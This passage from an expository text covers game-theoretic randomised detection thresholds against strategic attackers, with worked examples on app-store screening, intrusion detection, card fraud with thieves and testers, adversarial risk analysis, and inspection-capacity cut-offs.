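The commitment and Nash solutions differ mainly in what the attackers do. If the defender announces the probabilities first, attackers choose the single strength that benefits them most. In the experiments below, that is the lowest threshold the defender ever uses, so strategic attacks always pass, and the defender benefits only because they are weaker.

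If neither side commits, attackers can't use a single attack strength, because the defender would adjust to it. They have to randomise too, and some of their attacks are then stronger. Lisý and colleagues identify this as the main reason the defender's losses are higher in the Nash equilibrium.

### How many thresholds are enough

A threshold can take any value in a range, but the computation needs a finite list. Lisý and colleagues prove a limit on how much the defender can lose by using such a list. Let δ be the most that either b(τ) or A·M(τ) varies between two neighbouring thresholds on the list. Then a committed defender who uses only listed thresholds can get within 2δ of the best possible result. The proof works by moving the probability in each gap to the ends of the gap, while keeping attackers in the gap they had already chosen. The defender loses at most δ through a higher b and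 at most δ through a stronger attack. Similarly, in an equilibrium of the game restricted to the list, neither side could gain more than 2δ by switching to a threshold not on the list.

About 120 thresholds keep the error below 5 per cent if the two costs each range from 0 to 1, M never falls, and b is convex. The defender can also drop any threshold for which b alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed threshold, since using it could only raise the total cost.

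In some games, however, no finite list is quite as good as the full range. In the example that proves this, thresholds run from 0 to 1 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − τ. The detection rate is twice that, up to a maximum of 1. Both kinds of error cost 1, there are two strategic attackers for every ordinary one, r(τ) is 1 + τ and F is 1. The defender does best to deter every strategic attack, which requires

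$$G(\tau) \ge \frac{1+\tau}{2+\tau}.$$

This bound rises smoothly from 1/2 at τ = 0 to 3/5 at τ = 1/2, where b is lowest. With a finite list of thresholds, G rises in steps, and each step has to come early enough to keep G above the bound. The defender therefore uses the low thresholds, which cause the most false alarms, more often than the bound requires. Adding another threshold always helps the defender a little.

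Adding more thresholds soon brings little further benefit, though. The best fixed threshold in this example is 0, which flags everything and gives the defender a loss of 1. Mixing thresholds 0 and 1/2 reduces the loss to 0.8, and adding a third at 1/4 reduces it to 0.789. Mixing over the full range of thresholds reduces it to 0.777, so the second threshold provides about 90 per cent of the possible reduction.

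Mixing thresholds is already common in ROC analysis, for a different purpose. Suppose a detector catches 60 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 70 per cent at 20 and 90 per cent at 30. Tossing a coin to choose between the first and third settings also gives a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent but catches 75 per cent of attacks, so textbooks advise replacing the middle setting with the coin toss. Lisý and colleagues point out that this advice is wrong when attackers respond to the detector. Attackers facing the middle setting attack just below its threshold, while those facing the coin toss may choose a stronger attack that passes half the time or a weaker one that always passes, and the defender's loss can be quite different.

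### Savings on an intrusion detector

Lisý and colleagues tested the method on ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector. They set the false-alarm cost at 15, the penalty at 2 and the highest attack gain at 10, with equal numbers of strategic and ordinary attackers. The two main examples were detecting password cracking and detecting Skype supernodes (computers that relay other users' traffic), each with 11 possible thresholds.

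In the commitment solution, the defender has a 54 per cent chance of using the high threshold that minimises b and a 13.5 per cent chance of using a much lower one, which has a false-alarm rate just under 80 per cent. Strategic attackers respond by attacking at less than half the strength they would use against the best fixed threshold. In both examples, the defender's expected cost falls by more than 10 per cent.

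Compared with the best fixed threshold that takes strategic attackers into account, randomising reduced the cost on 34 other ROC curves by 5 to 20 per cent with commitment (15 on average) and by 0.5 to 14 per cent in the Nash equilibrium (9 on average). In the two main examples, that fixed threshold was only slightly better than the standard one, so most of the benefit came from randomising.

These savings were calculated from the model's payoffs, not measured in live attacks. The low threshold would also be hard to use in practice, because few security teams could investigate so many alarms. Whenever it is used, it flags almost four in five benign events, which by itself adds about 11 percentage points to the average false-alarm rate.

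Lisý and colleagues also limited the defender to two thresholds, the best fixed one and one other, and still found substantial savings. Increasing the attackers' penalty reduced the need for the second threshold. At a penalty of 5, using the lowest threshold often enough stopped strategic attacks altogether.

### What secrecy is worth

So far, attackers have known the probability of each threshold but not which one was drawn. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) gives a recent example from the detection of hidden transmissions, where the detector draws a new threshold for each block of transmission and the sender and a jammer know only the probabilities. In other settings, attackers may see the threshold in use or have to infer it from past decisions.

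Randomising doesn't help the defender if attackers can see which rule was drawn, as Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*. Each rule then gives the defender the same loss as it would if used permanently. The expected loss from randomising is an average of these losses, so it can't be lower than the loss from always using the best rule.

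The app store's best mixture loses 235 per 1,000 submissions when attackers know only the probabilities. If they see each draw before submitting, the losses are as follows.

| Rule drawn | Probability | Attackers' choice if they see it | Loss per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.25 | Input 3 | 400 |
| Flag input 3 | 0.50 | Input 2 | 290 |
| Flag inputs 2 and 3 | 0.25 | Input 1 | 460 |
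| Average | | | 360 |

The best fixed threshold loses 290 per 1,000 submissions and the hidden mixture loses 235, so randomising in secret reduces the store's loss by 55. If the draw always leaks, the store loses 70 more than it would with the fixed threshold. The mixture still does better than the fixed threshold if attackers see fewer than about 44 per cent of the draws.

The risk of leaks also gives the store a reason to prefer threshold rules. Its alternative mixture, which flags only input 2 a quarter of the time and only input 3 otherwise, works just as well when attackers can't see the draws. If they could, the store would lose 385, because they would all choose input 3 whenever only input 2 was flagged.

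An attacker who can't see the threshold may be able to find it by testing. If the defender keeps one of 100 possible thresholds for a month, an attacker can start in the middle of the range and halve it with each test, which takes at most seven tests. If the defender draws a new threshold for every input, the same tests reveal only the probability of each threshold, which attackers already know in the model. The defender therefore has to redraw the threshold faster than attackers can test.

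### Learning a classifier from its decisions

Attackers can also copy classifiers other than thresholds. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier of some type from data, an attacker can efficiently copy it from a record of its decisions. The attacker's problem is easier because the defender has to approximate the true difference between malicious and benign inputs, which may not fit the chosen type of classifier exactly, while the attacker is copying a classifier of that type. Lowd and Meek's methods worked on linear classifiers and required the attacker to choose queries, whereas this result covers any learnable type and requires only a sample of past decisions.

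Randomising makes the attacker's copy less accurate. Suppose the defender uses classifier 1 with probability m and classifier 2 otherwise, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best copy is whichever classifier the defender uses more often. This copy is wrong when the defender uses the other classifier on an input where the two disagree, so its error rate is Δ × min(m, 1 − m), which is highest when m is one half.

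The defender also wants accurate decisions. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates without any attack, with classifier 2 at least as good as classifier 1, and let w be the weight the defender gives to misleading the attacker. The defender maximises

$$w\,\Delta \min(m, 1-m) - (1-w)\,[m e_1 + (1-m) e_2].$$

This is a straight line between m = 0 and m = 1/2, and beyond 1/2 it falls or (in a special case) stays level, so the best m is always 0 or 1/2. The defender should mix evenly (m = 1/2) if wΔ > (1 − w)(e₁ − e₂) and use only the better classifier (m = 0) if the inequality is reversed. For example, if the error rates are 8 and 5 per cent and the classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of inputs, the defender should mix evenly when w is above about 0.23.

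This formula leaves out what attackers do with their copy, so Vorobeychik and Li add two kinds of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that fools one of the classifiers. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. Using each classifier half the time is then always best, however accurate the classifiers are, and reduces the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2.

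That reduction can be very small. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Δ is at most e₁ + e₂. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, at least 95 per cent of targeted attacks still succeed. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that better classifiers give worse protection against targeted attacks, because they resemble each other more, though they don't recommend using bad ones. In their experiments on the Enron email collection, switching between two spam filters trained on separate features made them harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters had more training data and became more alike.

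The second kind of attack is indiscriminate and affects a broad class of inputs. In the simplest version, the attack spoils a fixed share of decisions whatever the defender does, so the defender can only reduce mistakes on the rest, usually by always using the better classifier. One exception is when the better classifier is much easier to attack, because using each classifier half the time can then draw attackers to the other one. In a more complicated version, where the attack depends on whether a decision was correct, the best choice can also be an uneven mix, though Vorobeychik and Li expect this to be unusual.

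### Why the equilibrium weights are uneven

This choice between even mixing and none differs from the equilibrium of Dritsoula and colleagues, where each threshold's probability is proportional to the step in attack gain, because the attacker's payoffs are different. In a targeted attack on two classifiers, the attacker gains the same from fooling either one. In the app store, the attacker gains more from getting past a lax rule than from getting past a strict one, and the probabilities have to cancel that difference.

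A small change to the targeted attack connects the two results. Suppose an attack that fools one classifier never fools the other, and attacks on classifiers 1 and 2 earn g₁ and g₂ when they succeed and nothing otherwise. The attacker has no preference between them when mg₁ = (1 − m)g₂, which gives

$$m = \frac{g_2}{g_1 + g_2}.$$

If the gains are equal, the defender should use each classifier half the time. If attacks on classifier 2 earn three times as much, the defender should use classifier 1 three quarters of the time. A defender who knows that some successful attacks are worth more than others should therefore not rely on an even split.

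The attackers also have different options. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker has to choose one of two given classifiers to attack. An attacker who knew both well enough could look for an input that fools both. If one exists, no mixture of the two classifiers would catch it. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the defender can always include a rule that flags such an input.

### Randomising when disguise is costly

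Randomising can also help in strategic classification, where people spend money or effort to change their features. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the designer announce a probability distribution over classifiers and draw a new classifier for each person. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, because the designer can always put all the probability on a single classifier. Geary and Gouk prove that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed classifier still makes some errors after people have responded to it and there are two equally good classifiers with no best response in common.

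Suppose two spam filters each look at a different feature. Disguising a feature costs a spammer 0.6, and getting a message delivered is worth 1. Against either filter alone, the spammer disguises the feature it looks at and always gets through. If a coin toss decides which filter checks each message, disguising one feature gets a message through only half the time, and disguising both costs 1.2. Neither is worthwhile, so spammers stop disguising their messages, and whichever filter is used catches them. If each disguise cost only 0.4, spammers would disguise both features and get through despite the coin toss.

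The defender could also stop these spammers by running both filters on every message and blocking whatever either one flags. But if each filter wrongly flags a different 5 per cent of honest mail, running both blocks 10 per cent of it, while choosing one filter by coin toss blocks only 5. The advantage of randomising depends on which fixed classifiers are available.

Geary and Gouk's proof also assumes that people damage a classifier most when they respond to that classifier in particular. This is reasonable for a filter that only attackers try to fool, but less so for loans or university places, where qualified applicants also adjust their features. In the linear example of the previous section, the raised threshold worked because qualified people moved up to meet it. A random rule could cause more errors if it discouraged them from doing so.

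In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) let both sides randomise. This is realistic, since malware writers already pad their code with random bytes and spammers add random words. Hiding the exact classifier forces an attacker to change each sample more to evade detection as often. Each side in this game chooses the settings of a given type of probability distribution, so an equilibrium isn't guaranteed. They prove that one exists if each side's expected loss is continuous and has no separate dips as that side varies its own settings (quasi-convexity). In tests on spam and on malware in PDF files, they report a better balance between detection and false alarms than existing secure classifiers achieve, even against attacks they hadn't designed for.

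### When announcing the probabilities makes no difference

A defender often doesn't know whether attackers have studied its probabilities. This uncertainty matters only if the commitment and Nash solutions differ. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a small game in which they differ. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
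|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which is better than b whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between a and b, the follower is indifferent between c and d and can play d, which gives the leader 2.5 on average. Commitment never gives the leader less than a Nash equilibrium would, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can usually ensure this by adjusting the probabilities slightly.

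In zero-sum games, the two solutions give the same payoffs. The app store's game is equivalent to a zero-sum one, so the store loses 235 whether or not it announces its probabilities. It also has no incentive to depart from those probabilities, unlike a store that has announced a fixed rule.

The store's payoff can change, though, if attacks do more harm than they earn the attacker. In the earlier example, where each malicious app of kind 1 did 10 units of harm but earned its owner only 1, the equilibrium loss was 325. If the store can commit, it can announce a detection probability just under three quarters for input 3 and leave the others as they were. Every attacker then strictly prefers input 3, and the loss falls to about 235. Without commitment, the store wouldn't keep to that probability, because with 100 attackers on input 3 it would flag that input every time.

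Korzhyk and colleagues give a broader condition for security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets. Los Angeles airport has used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used one to assign marshals to flights. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, every commitment strategy is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then use the commitment strategy without knowing whether attackers are watching. In their experiments, exceptions were very rare even where the condition failed, but fairly common when an attacker could hit several targets at once. Lin and colleagues, whose intruders can attack several targets over a network, also identify a weighted zero-sum case in which the two payoffs are equal.

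In the ROC game, the solutions generally differ, as the average savings of 15 and 9 per cent suggest. If we ignore the option of not attacking, they coincide when the defender's loss from a missed attack is proportional to r(τ) + F, the attacker's gain from passing rather than getting caught. A defender whose loss is proportional to r(τ) alone, as in the password example, doesn't meet this condition unless the penalty F is zero or every attack earns the same.

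Both solutions require the defender to know the attackers' payoffs. The Nash equilibrium also requires attackers to know the defender's payoffs, which Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify. Attackers who can observe the probabilities don't need to know the defender's payoffs, because they only have to respond to the probabilities.

### Treating identical users differently

The most obvious objection to random thresholds is that two honest people can do the same thing and get different results. The app store's best mixture flags one in four honest developers who submit an app of kind 2, and the store can give them no reason except the random draw. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that regulations may limit the use of random classifiers in some areas, and suggest that regulators may need to reconsider those regulations.

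Honest users may also be worse off overall. The best fixed threshold flags 90 honest developers per 1,000 submissions, while the best mixture flags 135. The store still does better with the mixture because it loses 100 less to attacks, but the extra false alarms fall on honest developers, who gain little from that saving. If C leaves out some of the harm to developers, the mixture may not be an improvement.

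As a compromise, the store can flag half the submissions of input 3 and nothing else. This raises its loss slightly, from 235 to 245, and flags only 45 honest developers. Everyone who submits an app of kind 1 or 2 gets through, and developers of kind 3 do better than under the fixed threshold, which flags them all. It also helps if a flag leads to a further check instead of a rejection, since people already accept random checks at airports.

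Secrecy makes the process harder to trust, because a developer can't tell whether a rejection came from a fair draw or from someone's dislike of the app. But the store needs to hide only the draws. If the game is zero-sum, the store loses nothing by publishing the probabilities, and it can keep a record of past draws for an auditor to check against those probabilities.

Drawing a new threshold for every submission creates another problem if attackers can try again without penalty. An app with a detection probability of 0.75 needs four attempts on average to get through. The model assumes that the attacker suffers the full penalty at each detection, which makes repeated attempts unattractive, but a ban may do an attacker very little harm. The store could tie the draw to the app, so that resubmitting it always gives the same result. Attackers would then try small variations, and the store would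 have to recognise those as the same app.

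## Defending against attackers whose aims are unknown

The randomised rules described so far assume that all attackers value inputs in the same way and that the defender knows those values, but a bank can't rely on either assumption. A thief with a stolen card wants to buy something expensive, while a dealer in stolen card numbers may want only a tiny payment that proves a card still works. When a payment arrives, the bank doesn't know whether the thief, the dealer or neither sent it.

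Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extend the game of Dritsoula and colleagues to several types of attacker with different aims. The defender knows which types exist, how common each one is, and what each gains or loses on every input, but not the type of any particular attacker. The aims are therefore unknown only in a limited sense, and the model doesn't cover attackers of a type the defender doesn't know about.

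The payoffs are also more flexible. In the earlier game, attackers kept their gain even when caught and paid a fixed penalty, which Roussillon and Loiseau call unreasonable for bank fraud. In their game, an attacker of type i gains R_i(v) if input v passes and loses L_i(v) if the defender flags it. Both amounts can vary with v in any way, as can the false-alarm cost C(v). The defender still loses whatever the attacker gains, or a fixed multiple of it, so the game remains almost zero-sum.

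### The least detection that limits every type

Let G_i be the most that the defender allows type i to earn. If the defender flags input v with probability π(v), an attacker of type i who sends it expects to earn

$$R_i(v) - \pi(v)\,[R_i(v) + L_i(v)].$$

Keeping this at or below G_i requires

$$\pi(v) \ge \frac{R_i(v) - G_i}{R_i(v) + L_i(v)}.$$

The defender can't see who sent the input, so one detection probability has to satisfy this condition for every type. The smallest one that does is

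$$\pi_G(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{R_i(v) - G_i}{R_i(v) + L_i(v)}\right\}.$$

Flagging more would only add false alarms. With only one type of attacker, this reduces to the earlier formulas for the app store and spam blocking.

The defender then has to choose the limits G_i. If s_i is the share of attackers who belong to type i, the loss per input is

$$p \sum_i s_i G_i + (1-p)\sum_v C(v)\,P(v \mid \text{benign})\,\pi_G(v).$$

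Lower limits reduce the first term and increase the second. Their sum is convex and piecewise linear, so a linear program can minimize it.

Searching only among rules of this form cannot miss a better one. For any rule, let G_i be the most that type i can earn against it. The rule must flag each input at least as often as π_G does, because π_G flags each input as rarely as possible while holding every type to those limits. Replacing the rule with π_G therefore adds no false alarms and lets no type earn more.

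Some combinations of limits can't be reached exactly, because holding one type of attacker to its limit can push another below its own. The formula then overstates the loss, but this does no harm. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that at the best combination each type earns exactly its limit. The resulting rule is the defender's strategy in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each type of attacker responds as well as it can and the defender does best on average over the types.

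### A threshold on detection probability

To apply the rule, the defender draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the single-type game, and flags every input v with π_G(v) ≥ t. This is a threshold rule on π_G instead of on attack gain. It flags an input if at least one type could still earn its limit or more there when caught with probability t.

Such a draw works for any set of detection probabilities, so the important part of the result is the formula for π_G. In the app store, the thresholds had unequal probabilities because the attack gains rose in unequal steps. Here π_G already accounts for those steps, so a uniform draw is enough.

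With one type and a fixed penalty, π_G rises with the attack gain, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order. If the penalty varies, the two orders can differ even with one type. In one of Roussillon and Loiseau's simulated games, inputs are numbered from 0 to 100, and each input's number is its value to the attacker. A caught attacker loses 30 times the last digit of that number. Attackers send 20 per cent of inputs, honest inputs follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm.

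The best limit in this game is 23. An attacker caught using input 30 loses nothing, so the defender has to flag that input with probability 7/30, or 23 per cent. An attacker caught using input 39 loses 270, so a probability of 16/309, or 5 per cent, is enough. A threshold on gain would flag input 39 at least as often as input 30, so most of its flags on input 39 would be unnecessary.

If the payoffs are linear in the features, the rule for a given t uses one linear classifier for each type of attacker and flags an input if any of the classifiers flags it.

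### Thieves and card testers

Ranking by gain can fail more seriously when there are different types of attacker. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments, including 50 from thieves and 50 from card testers. As in the app store example, a flag leaves either type of attacker 4 worse off, and a false alarm leaves the bank 1 worse off. Thieves prefer large payments and testers prefer small ones.

| Payment | Honest per 1,000 | Gain to a thief | Gain to a tester | Detection probability if the bank considers only thieves | Detection probability if it considers both |
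|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 720 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 90 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bank that thought all 100 attackers were thieves would flag half of the large payments. Thieves could then earn at most 2 each, and the bank would expect to lose 245, including 45 from false alarms. But testers send small payments, which the bank never flags, so they would earn the full 4 each and the bank would actually lose 345.

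The bank can't solve this by adjusting a threshold on the thieves' gain. Any such threshold that flags small payments also flags medium ones, and most honest payments are medium. To flag half the small payments, the bank would also have to flag at least 360 honest medium payments. The bank loses at least 345 with any mixture of these thresholds.

If the bank instead sets a limit of 2 for both types, the formula gives a detection probability of 0.5 for small and large payments and zero for medium ones. The loss falls to 290, with 200 going to attackers and 90 to false alarms. In practice, the bank tosses a coin for each payment, and on heads it flags the payment if it is small or large. This rule flags both ends of the range but not the middle, and the single-type theorem made such rules unnecessary when there is only one type of attacker.

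The best defence also depends on the number of testers. Reducing what each tester can earn by 1 means flagging another quarter of the small payments, which adds 22.5 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only with more than 22.5 testers. With 5 testers and 95 thieves, the bank should flag no small payments, and each tester would earn 4.

Rarity also helped attackers in a simulation by Roussillon and Loiseau, who added a second type of attacker to the game with inputs from 0 to 100. The second type's payoffs mirror the first's, so it prefers low inputs. When the two types are equally common, the first sends more rewarding inputs than it did alone, because the defender has less to gain by catching it. When the second type makes up only 5 per cent of attackers, the first loses most of that advantage and the second does better. The second type also has an advantage that doesn't depend on its rarity,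 since honest users often send the low inputs it prefers.

### A rule for card payments

Roussillon and Loiseau also apply their method to a public dataset of 284,807 card payments made by Europeans in September 2013, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. They assume a single type of attacker, who gains the amount of the payment if it passes and nothing if the bank flags it. Flagging an honest payment costs the bank a fraction l of the amount.

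They find that the bank should flag a 700-euro payment with probability about 0.9 if l is 0.006, and about 0.1 if l is 0.074. The rest of the rule follows from these figures. For a payment of A euros, the formula gives

$$\pi_G(A) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{G}{A}\right\}.$$

The bank passes every payment up to G euros. Above G, it flags payments just often enough that a fraudster expects to earn G from a payment of any size. G is about 70 euros if the detection probability at 700 euros is 0.9, and about 630 euros if it is 0.1.

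The best value of G depends on how many honest payments are larger than G. An honest payment above G costs the bank an average of l(A − G) in false alarms, so raising G by one euro saves l on each of them. It also lets each fraudster earn one euro more. The two effects balance when

$$P(A > G \mid \text{benign}) = \frac{p}{(1-p)\,l}.$$

When l is 0.006, the right-hand side is 0.29, so 29 per cent of honest payments are larger than G and face some risk of a flag. That share falls to 2.3 per cent when l is 0.074. If l is below about 0.0017, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bank should flag everything. Roussillon and Loiseau found the same result in a similar artificial game with l at 0.001.

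As in the earlier games, the malicious probability q settles at the standard cut-off wherever the bank flags at random. For a payment of A euros, the inspection value is A and the false-alarm cost is lA, so

$$q = \frac{lA}{lA + A} = \frac{l}{1+l}.$$

The amount cancels, so q is the same for every payment that the bank sometimes flags. It is about 0.6 per cent when l is 0.006 and 6.9 per cent when l is 0.074. If several types used the same input, the inspection value would be the average over the attackers who sent it.

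Roussillon and Loiseau replaced each fraud in the data with a simulated attacker who responds perfectly to the bank's rule, so none of this tests the rule against real fraudsters. Only the fraud rate and the honest payments are real. They used only the amount of each payment, leaving out its time and 28 anonymised features, and they say the example is not ready for practical use.

The costs are also optimistic. With l at 0.006, refusing a legitimate 100-euro payment costs the bank 60 cents, whereas in Elkan's example refusing a legitimate 100-dollar payment costs 22 dollars. A bank with costs like Elkan's would flag far fewer payments.

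### Learning the limits from past data

The defender would need to know the base rate, the share of each type and the distribution of honest inputs to calculate the best limits directly. Roussillon and Loiseau show that a labelled sample can replace all three. The defender scores a set of limits by averaging over the sample, counting G_i for each attack of type i and C(v)π_G(v) for each honest input. A linear program then finds the limits with the lowest average. The defender needs to know the payoffs only for the inputs in the sample, plus the range in which each limit must lie.

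The calculation uses only the type of each attack in the sample, not the input that the attacker chose. If attackers change their inputs, the sample is still valid as long as the number of each type stays the same. A standard classifier learns from the inputs that attackers used, so it goes out of date when they switch to others.

As the sample grows, the chance of failing to find the exact best limits eventually shrinks exponentially, though Roussillon and Loiseau can't say how fast in a given case. In the worst case, the expected extra loss falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size.

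Their simulations suggest that fairly small samples are enough to get close to the lowest possible loss. In an artificial version of the card game with 25,692 possible amounts, 5,000 examples brought the average loss very close to that minimum. With 284,807 examples, as in the real dataset, every run found the exact best limit. In random games with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which give 524,288 possible inputs, a sample of 100 never gave the exact best limits but usually came close to the lowest loss.

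Roussillon and Loiseau conclude that strategic attackers make learning easier. The defender has to learn only one number per type, whereas against attackers who don't adapt, the best classifier could be almost any division of the inputs into two groups, and finding it would take a lot of data. This is true in their model, but it depends on the defender knowing the payoffs, which determine how to rank inputs. A defender who also had to estimate the payoffs from data would lose much of this advantage.

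The model can also include attackers who always behave the same way. For each input, the defender subtracts the expected benefit of catching them from the false-alarm cost, then solves the game as before. This works as long as the false-alarm cost is larger than the benefit. Where it isn't, the defender should always flag the input.

### Learning while attacks arrive

A defender with no past data can start with any limits and adjust them after each input. In Roussillon and Loiseau's algorithm, the defender learns who sent the input and then makes one of three changes:

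- If the sender was an attacker of type i, it lowers G_i by 1/√t, where t now stands for the number of inputs so far.
- If the sender was honest and the input had some chance of a flag, it raises the limit of the type responsible for that chance. The increase is 1/√t times C(v)/[R_i(v) + L_i(v)].
- If the sender was honest and the input had no chance of a flag, it changes nothing.

So attacks make the rule stricter and honest inputs make it more lenient, by smaller steps as time goes on.

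Roussillon and Loiseau measure the algorithm's performance by its regret, which is how much more the defender loses than it would have lost by using the best fixed set of detection probabilities from the start. They calculate the second loss using the attacks that would have been made against that set, since attackers would have responded to it differently. After T inputs, the regret is at most

$$\frac{W^2\sqrt{T}}{2} + \left(\sqrt{T} - \frac{1}{2}\right)S^2.$$

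W is the greatest distance between two sets of limits, and S is the larger of 1 and the highest value of C(v)/[R_i(v) + L_i(v)]. The bound grows with √T, so the average regret per input shrinks towards zero. A defender who adjusted every detection probability separately would have a similar bound, but W² would equal the number of possible inputs, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature.

The bound is very loose in practice. In the random games, the bound on regret was at least 150,000 after 50,000 inputs, but the actual regret stayed below 5,000. Adding features made little difference, while adding attacker types increased the regret. The limits came close to their best values within about 10,000 inputs.

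The harder requirement is that the defender has to find out after every decision whether the sender was honest and, if not, what type of attacker it was. A bank learns about many missed frauds when cardholders complain, but a company may never discover an intrusion that its detector missed. Feedback can also be missing for flagged inputs, since a customer whose payment is refused may just use another card.

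Missing feedback about attacks makes the rule too lenient. If the bank in the card study learned of only half its frauds, it would act as though fraud were half as common. With l at 0.006, it would raise G until only 14 per cent of honest payments were above it, instead of 29 per cent. If it didn't learn which flagged payments were honest, the rule would be too strict, because only the honest payments that passed would push G back up.

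### Forecasting attackers instead of solving the game

When an attacker's aims are unknown, adversarial risk analysis assigns probabilities to what the attacker might do and chooses the defence with the highest expected payoff. The idea goes back to *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982), which explored what happens to game theory if players hold subjective probabilities about each other.

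An adversary-aware classifier keeps the standard rule and changes only the probability that goes into it. In his thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Víctor Gallego contrasts it with an ordinary classifier, which treats the features it receives as the original ones. The adversary-aware classifier estimates how likely the input is to be malicious, given that an attacker may already have altered it.

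Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, estimate this probability by simulation. To judge an input, the defender:

1. draws an original input from clean data and a label for it;
2. leaves it unchanged if the label is benign;
3. otherwise draws a possible set of attacker's gains and beliefs, and works out the disguise that such an attacker would choose;
4. keeps the original if the result matches the input it actually received, or comes close enough.

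After many repetitions, the defender averages the probabilities that the originals it kept are malicious, then compares expected payoffs as usual. Using the simulated labels too would be more accurate, because only attackers alter anything in this model. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so for large problems Gallego and colleagues simulate the attacks during training instead.

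Dalvi and colleagues' corrected spam filter is close to a special case of adversarial risk analysis, and it also worked out the likely originals of each message. Naveiro and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, note that a defender who knew the attacker's preferences and beliefs could predict with certainty which originals the attacker would turn into a given input. Adversarial risk analysis replaces this certainty with probabilities.

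The attacker's gains are fairly easy to represent in this way. The attacker's beliefs about the classifier are harder, as Gallego and colleagues acknowledge, because they depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest continuing this reasoning until the defender has no information about the next level, then using a distribution that favours no particular belief. Gallego and colleagues stop earlier, assuming that attackers expect a classifier that already makes a rough allowance for disguise, with some uncertainty around that guess.

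### The case for each approach

Rios Insua and colleagues object that equilibrium methods assume too much shared knowledge. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each side knows the other's payoffs. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows private information, but both sides must still agree on the probabilities of the different player types and know that they agree. The researchers consider this assumption unrealistic in security because attackers try to hide such information.

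The objection is weaker against Roussillon and Loiseau's rule than against equilibrium methods in general. Their rule limits what each type of attacker can earn, whatever the attacker knows or believes about the defender. The defender still has to know the attackers' payoffs, though moderate mistakes may not matter much. For example, if a small payment were worth 5 to a card tester instead of 4, and the loss from a flag stayed at 4, each tester would earn 3 instead of 2.

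The best-known defence of equilibrium is John Harsanyi's *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), a reply to Kadane and Larkey. Harsanyi argued that ignoring equilibrium throws away the useful information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Even when players aren't fully rational, he thought, game theory could help them form sensible expectations about each other.

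In security, the choice also depends on how quickly attackers respond. Suppose the bank with thieves and testers forecasts that 30 thieves will send large payments, 30 testers will send small ones and the other 40 attackers will send medium ones. Small and large payments each have a malicious probability of 25 per cent, which is above the standard cut-off of 20 per cent, so the bank flags them all. It loses 260 if the forecast is right, but 380 if attackers notice and all switch to medium payments. With the randomised rule, it loses 290 in both cases.

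The forecast-based rule is therefore better only if the bank is more than 75 per cent sure that attackers won't respond. A bank using adversarial risk analysis could include the possibility that they will respond in its forecast. Rios Insua and colleagues allow for this in their model of attackers who observe the defence first, where the forecast depends on the defender's choice of rule. A bank that thought a response was likely would choose the randomised rule, if it were an option, over always flagging small and large payments.

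## Limited inspection capacity and targets of unequal value

The bank with thieves and card testers could flag as many payments as its rule required, and the only drawback was annoying honest customers. But if someone has to examine each flagged payment, the bank may have far more suspicious payments than its staff can check. That limit changes the standard cut-off even when attackers never adapt, and it determines how much they can earn when they do.

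### Ranking by value per hour

Suppose a fraud team has 100 hours a week to investigate three kinds of alert. The only loss from a false alarm is the time spent investigating it.

| Alert | Number | Malicious probability | Value of catching one | Hours per inspection | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | 200 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 120 |
| Account takeover | 100 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 | 200 |
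| Company invoice | 50 | 0.4 | 2,000 | 8 | 100 |

A team that starts with the highest malicious probability spends the whole week on card payments and recovers 12,000. One that starts with the highest expected value per alert gets through twelve and a half invoices and recovers 10,000. The best choice is to inspect all the account takeovers, which are the least likely to be malicious, and recover 20,000. Moving an hour from a low value per hour to a higher one always increases the total, so the team should work down the last column until its time runs out. (If the last alert doesn't fit into the remaining time, another combination may do slightly better.)

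The same rule can be written as a cut-off. Let k be the inspection time for an input and μ the value of one more hour of the team's time. Inspecting is worthwhile when qD − (1 − q)C is at least μk, or

$$q \ge \frac{C + \mu k}{C + D}.$$

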